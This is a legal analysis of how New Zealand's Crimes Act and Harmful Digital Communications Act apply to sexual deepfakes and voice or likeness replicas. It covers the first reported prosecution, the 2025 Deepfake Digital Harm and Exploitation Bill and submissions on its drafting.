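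Austin and Ginsburg found problems in the bill too. It would let people license their likeness "in whole", so someone might unknowingly give up every use of it. A singer who licensed a replica might also have no protection if the buyer made it perform a white supremacist anthem. The bill also didn't provide for site-blocking orders, which require internet providers to block particular websites. Austin and Ginsburg thought these orders might be the only practical relief for victims of deepfakes on foreign sites. At least 50 countries have them, but New Zealand does not.

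The two approaches differ most when a replica is openly labelled. Barnes and Barraclough thought a clear statement that a recording was not real would drastically limit the subject's ability to claim control or harm under privacy law. This makes sense for the candidate, whose complaint is that voters might believe the clip. But a label does little for a voice actor whose client replaces her with a clone and says so. Nobody is deceived and she may not be humiliated, but she has lost the work. Fair trading law doesn't help her much either, because it protects consumers from being misled. Huthwaite told Melnitzer there was a good argument that New Zealand had "a real gap" here.

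Barnes and Barraclough's claim that existing law protected these interests is therefore too strong for people who earn a living from their face or voice. Barnes and Barraclough's worry about people selling their identities is still a good reason to limit any new right. Parliament could let people sue over unauthorised replicas and grant narrow licences, but bar them from selling the right itself.

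## Sexual deepfakes and the case for changing the law

In 2019, the only criminal provision that Barnes and Barraclough recommended Parliament amend was section 216G of the Crimes Act, which defines an "intimate visual recording". Whether making a sexual deepfake is a crime depends partly on whether the section is mainly about capturing images or manipulating them.

### What section 216G covers

Parliament added the section in the *Crimes (Intimate Covert Filming) Amendment Act 2006*. It covers a visual recording made "in any medium using any device" without the subject's knowledge or consent. The subject must be somewhere they would reasonably expect privacy, and must be naked or in underwear, engaged in intimate sexual activity, or doing something like showering or undressing. A separate part covers pictures taken under or through clothing. Making, possessing or publishing such a recording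 is an offence punishable by up to three years in prison.

Barnes and Barraclough found no sign that the offence was originally meant for deepfakes, but concluded that a prosecutor "would be justified" in using it against them. They argued that "any device" could include manipulation software, and that a recording "of" a person might only need to depict them. They also thought a deepfake differed from an ordinary digital photograph only in degree.

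Barnes and Barraclough had more trouble with face-swaps, which put the victim's face on someone else's naked body, so the person who needs protection is not the person exposed. They pointed out that the section refers first to "the person" who is the subject and then to "a person" who is naked, so it could mean two different people.

A court might well reject this ingenious reading, because a person whose naked image came entirely from software was never in a private place. The offence's history also suggests that it was meant to cover images taken with a camera. Phil Goff, the justice minister who introduced the original bill, said that no existing provision specifically prohibited taking a photograph or other visual record of a nude person. The Spinoff's *How were the alleged actions of the PM's press secretary not illegal?* describes the definition as limited to covert filming. Barnes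 and Barraclough accepted that the wording was open to doubt, so they wanted Parliament or the courts to settle it.

### The problem of intent

The HDCA has two offences that might apply when someone posts a sexual deepfake. Under section 22, prosecutors must prove that the person posting it intended to cause serious emotional distress, that the post caused it, and that the post would have distressed an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position.

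Until 2022, victims of genuine "revenge porn" faced the same hurdle. Parliament removed it for them with the *Harmful Digital Communications (Unauthorised Posting of Intimate Visual Recording) Amendment Act 2022*, which added section 22A. The section makes it an offence to post an intimate visual recording without reasonable excuse, knowing that the subject has not consented or being reckless about whether they have. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent to cause harm. A person under 16 cannot consent.

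But section 22A relies on the HDCA's own definition of an intimate visual recording, which also describes a person in a private place. Someone who posts a real nude photograph can therefore be convicted without proof of intent, while someone who posts an equally realistic synthetic one can probably be convicted only under section 22.

Parliament had a chance to prevent this. Netsafe says that it and YouthLaw, a legal service for young people, asked the committee considering the 2022 amendment to make sure the definition covered synthetic images. The lawyer Arran Hunt, one of many submitters who suggested the same change, told The Spinoff in *Pornographic deepfakes are ruining lives* that the suggestion did not get past the submissions stage. This makes it harder to argue that nobody had noticed the gap. It also lets defence lawyers argue that section 22A excludes deepfakes, since Parliament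 left the definition alone after people had asked for the change.

Barnes and Barraclough underestimated the problem of having to prove intent under the HDCA. Their summary of the act's limits did not mention this requirement, which became the main complaint about the act.

Intent is hard to prove because many people who make sexual deepfakes have another motive. Hunt listed money, a laugh, peer pressure and attention. The Spinoff also reports that a Muslim teenager's relationship with her family suffered after someone made a fake nude image of her as a "joke". A person who really thought it was a joke may have caused serious distress without intending to.

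Laura McClure, an ACT party MP, drafted the 2025 bill to deal with this. In July 2026 she told a parliamentary committee that police found it hard to prosecute under the existing law. In some cases she knew of, police did not "tend to take this any further", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026). This is second-hand evidence from the bill's sponsor, but it fits Hunt's account of why people make these images.

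Demand for Netsafe's help is growing. It received a record 6,404 complaints under the HDCA in the 2025 financial year, and the total for the following year was already more than 22 percent higher with a few days to go. Complaints involving deepfakes and other synthetic media more than doubled in a year. Netsafe did not give their number in its submission, and some concerned impersonation or other conduct that the bill would not cover. Some of the worst cases were already criminal. In one, an offender used a fake sexual image to demand money from a minor, which is blackmail under existing law.

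### The first prosecution

New Zealand's first reported prosecution for a sexual deepfake showed that a conviction was possible under existing law, but the conviction depended heavily on the victim and her family.

News reports date the case differently because it went through several stages. In October 2025, 1News' *Attempt to close deepfake porn loophole to go before Parliament* (2025) described the prosecution as having already happened, while RNZ (2025) placed it in early November. Higgins (2026), *'Yes, this kind of crime is sexual'*, gives the fullest chronology. Police laid charges in December 2024, the man pleaded guilty in September 2025, and the North Shore District Court sentenced him on 22 May 2026 to 24 months' intensive supervision.

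The victim, Summer Murphy, was 19 in 2024, when the man targeted her and three other young women. He took photographs from their social media accounts and turned them into pornographic images. Dozens of the images of Murphy appeared on a pornography website under her real name, and her friends and family received copies. The judge ruled that this was sexual offending, and Murphy considered the ruling important for future victims. She thought supervision was a better sentence than prison because the man would get help.

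Murphy's father played a large part in identifying him. Murphy then got him to confess by phone, and he said he had felt rejected by her at high school. His confession gave prosecutors the evidence of motive they needed to show that he meant to hurt her. McClure told RNZ that it was generally "next to impossible" for victims to get such evidence.

Barnes and Barraclough had wanted to give existing law a chance to work. It worked in this case, but few victims can trace an anonymous offender and get him to explain himself. Because the man pleaded guilty, the case also didn't test the definition of an intimate visual recording at trial. The reports describe proof of intent as essential, which suggests that prosecutors relied on section 22 and not on Barnes and Barraclough's broad reading of section 216G, under which the making offence would not have required proof that he intended to cause harm.

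### What the 2025 bill would change

McClure's proposal is a member's bill, a bill from an MP who is not a minister. Officials drew it from the parliamentary ballot in October 2025. The *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2025) has only six clauses. It widens the definition of an intimate visual recording in both the Crimes Act and the HDCA so that the existing offences cover synthetic images, and it creates no new offence.

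The new definition includes a visual recording that someone has "created, synthesised, or altered" without the subject's knowledge or consent, if it appears to show the subject naked, in underwear, engaged in intimate sexual activity, showering, or undressing. The "subject" is anyone who is, "or appears to be", featured or depicted. This wording covers face-swaps, because it no longer matters whose body is in the picture. The part on synthetic recordings also leaves out the requirement of a private place.

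Suppose a 20-year-old university student uploads a clothed photograph of an adult classmate to a "nudify" website, which generates a fake nude image of her. He keeps it on his laptop for a month, then posts it in a group chat. When she finds out, he says that it was a joke and that he never expected her to see it.

| What he does | Existing law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the image | A crime only if a court accepts the broad reading of section 216G | Up to three years in prison |
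| Keeps it | A crime only on the same reading | Up to one year, or three if he keeps it in order to publish it |
| Posts it | A crime under section 22 if prosecutors prove he meant to cause serious distress | A crime under section 22A, or the Crimes Act publishing offence, without proof of that intent |

The biggest practical change is at the last stage, where his claim that it was a joke might defeat a charge under section 22 but would not be a defence to one under section 22A. Prosecutors would have to prove that he knew his classmate had not consented to the posting, or was reckless about whether they had. A friend who forwarded the image could be guilty on the same basis. After a conviction under the Crimes Act, the court could order the image destroyed and the laptop forfeited.

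The bill goes further by clearly making it a crime to create the image, even before anyone else sees it. The HDCA does not cover this because it applies only to communications. The case for an earlier offence is that the student has already used his classmate's likeness in a way she would never have agreed to, and can release the image at any time. The case against is that she may suffer no harm if he deletes it and nobody finds out.

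The penalties are also odd. Making the image would carry up to three years in prison, while posting it under section 22A carries up to two years or a fine of NZ$50,000. A higher penalty for the maker is reasonable for covert filming, because filming itself intrudes on the victim's privacy. It is harder to justify for a synthetic image that nobody has shared. However, prosecutors could also charge someone who posts the image with the Crimes Act publishing offence, which carries three years.

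### Disputes over the wording

The most important drafting problem is that the bill's new definition excludes synthetic images that the subject consented to creating. If a woman lets her partner make a synthetic nude image of her and he posts it after they separate, prosecutors would probably still have to prove intent under section 22. If he had posted a real photograph taken with her consent, section 22A would apply, because the HDCA's existing definition covers recordings made "with or without" the subject's knowledge or consent.

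Netsafe recommended using the same phrase for synthetic images. It also worried that a defendant could point to the victim's consent to the original photograph, even if she never agreed to its alteration. The Helen Clark Foundation (2026) asked for the HDCA to cover deepfakes made with consent but shared without it. This change is sensible for the HDCA because its offence is about posting. The Crimes Act should keep the requirement that the subject did not consent. Otherwise, couples who make synthetic images together could be committing a crime.

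The New Zealand Law Society supported the bill's aim but raised several other problems in its submission, *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), including the words "appears to be". In its example, someone makes and alters an intimate recording of a woman with her permission, and a second woman thinks the person in it looks like her. Close friends can tell the two women apart, but classmates or colleagues might not be able to. The bill does not specify whose impression counts, or whether the prosecution must prove that the second woman is a subject of the recording.

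The children's commissioner, Mana Mokopuna, instead strongly supported the wording "appears to be" in its submission on the *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill*, and urged the committee not to require photorealism or an identifiable victim. Parliament could reject a photorealism test and still answer the Law Society's question, because a crude fake with a woman's name attached plainly depicts her, even if nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Dropping identifiability altogether is harder, because the offences depend on whether a particular person consented.

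The Law Society also worried about satire. It gave the example of a video altered to show a politician in long woolly underpants because he wants to cut pensioners' winter heating payments. The video has no sexual content, but if he wears nothing else, it literally shows him "clad solely in undergarments". The Law Society suggested a defence for people who can prove that their image was solely satire or political comment. Putting the burden of proof on the defendant normally conflicts with the presumption of innocence, but the Law Society thought courts would probably accept it here. Parliament could avoid that difficulty by excluding non-sexual underwear images from the new definition.

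The word "created" could also cover too much. A newspaper photograph of a streaker at a rugby match arguably fits the new wording, because it shows him naked and was created without his consent. The present definition excludes it because he was not in a private place. A court would probably limit the new wording to synthetic images, since the bill's explanatory note is about deepfakes, but Parliament could make this explicit.

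Other submissions questioned who the law protects. The Law Society noted that the phrase "female breasts" might exclude transgender women if Parliament also passed a separate bill defining "female" by biology. It also asked whether a parent could consent for a child, for instance to altering an image for a clothing advertisement. Mana Mokopuna wanted to raise the age of consent to posting intimate images from 16 to 18, in line with the law on child sexual abuse material. ECPAT NZ (2026), which campaigns against child exploitation, thought the bill's definition was too narrow to cover the full range of harm.

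### Apps and platforms

The bill punishes the people who make and share images, but places no specific duties on the companies whose tools they use. In May 2025 McClure demonstrated how easy those tools are to find when she showed Parliament a fake nude picture of herself, made by uploading a photograph to a website that came up in a quick search.

Mana Mokopuna called for a ban on nudification tools, more accountability for technology companies, and a national online safety regulator. It also wanted better education about consent and online safety, and more money for Netsafe, which would probably receive more complaints if the bill passed. InternetNZ's *Deepfakes bill a good start* also argued that much more was needed. McClure herself told the committee that the bill was a "first step" and encouraged MPs to consider wider changes, including possible regulation of AI.

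Hunt disagreed about where responsibility should lie, and wanted the law to focus on the person who creates the image rather than on the app. His approach gives victims a clear defendant when they know who did it, as they may in a school or workplace. It does much less about a website that lets thousands of anonymous users make fake nudes.

A ban on tools designed mainly to undress people in photographs would be fairly easy to define. But general image generators can sometimes do the same thing, and New Zealand would struggle to enforce a ban against foreign websites, especially without site-blocking orders. Rules for platforms might therefore do more than a ban alone. Netsafe suggested that Parliament also consider remedies covering substantially similar images, because someone can regenerate or edit a fake after a court orders its removal. It did not want these wider questions to delay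 the current bill.

### A gap in the law or the expected amendment?

The bill looks much like the "nuanced amendment" that Barnes and Barraclough expected. It changes the definition they had singled out and leaves the offences unchanged. In a press release that Scoop carried as *Parliament Will Vote On ACT MP's Bill To Ban Deepfake Abuse*, McClure called the bill "a simple tweak to existing laws" and stressed that it would not ban a technology or create a new regulatory regime.

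But Barnes and Barraclough asked Parliament only to clarify what section 216G was for. They did not say that it should cover manipulation, and they asked for public input because a broad criminal offence could restrict free expression. They also did not ask for the change to the HDCA that would mean deepfake victims no longer had to prove intent. Their report came out before section 22A existed, so they did not consider whether that offence should cover synthetic images.

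The bill is also evidence that existing law fell short. Netsafe describes it both as filling a gap and as clarifying protections that already exist. Someone who has already made a sexual deepfake may have committed a crime if the bill only clarifies section 216G, but probably has not if it fills a gap. The stronger view is that it fills a gap, at least in practice, because the existing definitions centred on a person in a private place and the first reported conviction depended on a confession.

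Barnes and Barraclough were right about the form a change would take, but too confident about how well the law would work without it. Parliament shares responsibility for the delay, since it had their recommendation in 2019 and similar requests from submitters in 2021 but left the definitions unchanged in 2022.

When 1News asked the parties about the bill in October 2025, only Te Pāti Māori confirmed its support. Support was unanimous by the first reading in May 2026, as Dexter reported in *Deepfake bill gets unanimous support*. In late August the bill was still with the Social Services and Community Committee, whose report was due on 19 November, according to the New Zealand Parliament's page on the *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026). That deadline fell 12 days after the general election. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves for an election, so McClure's bill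 could continue only if the new Parliament voted to reinstate it.
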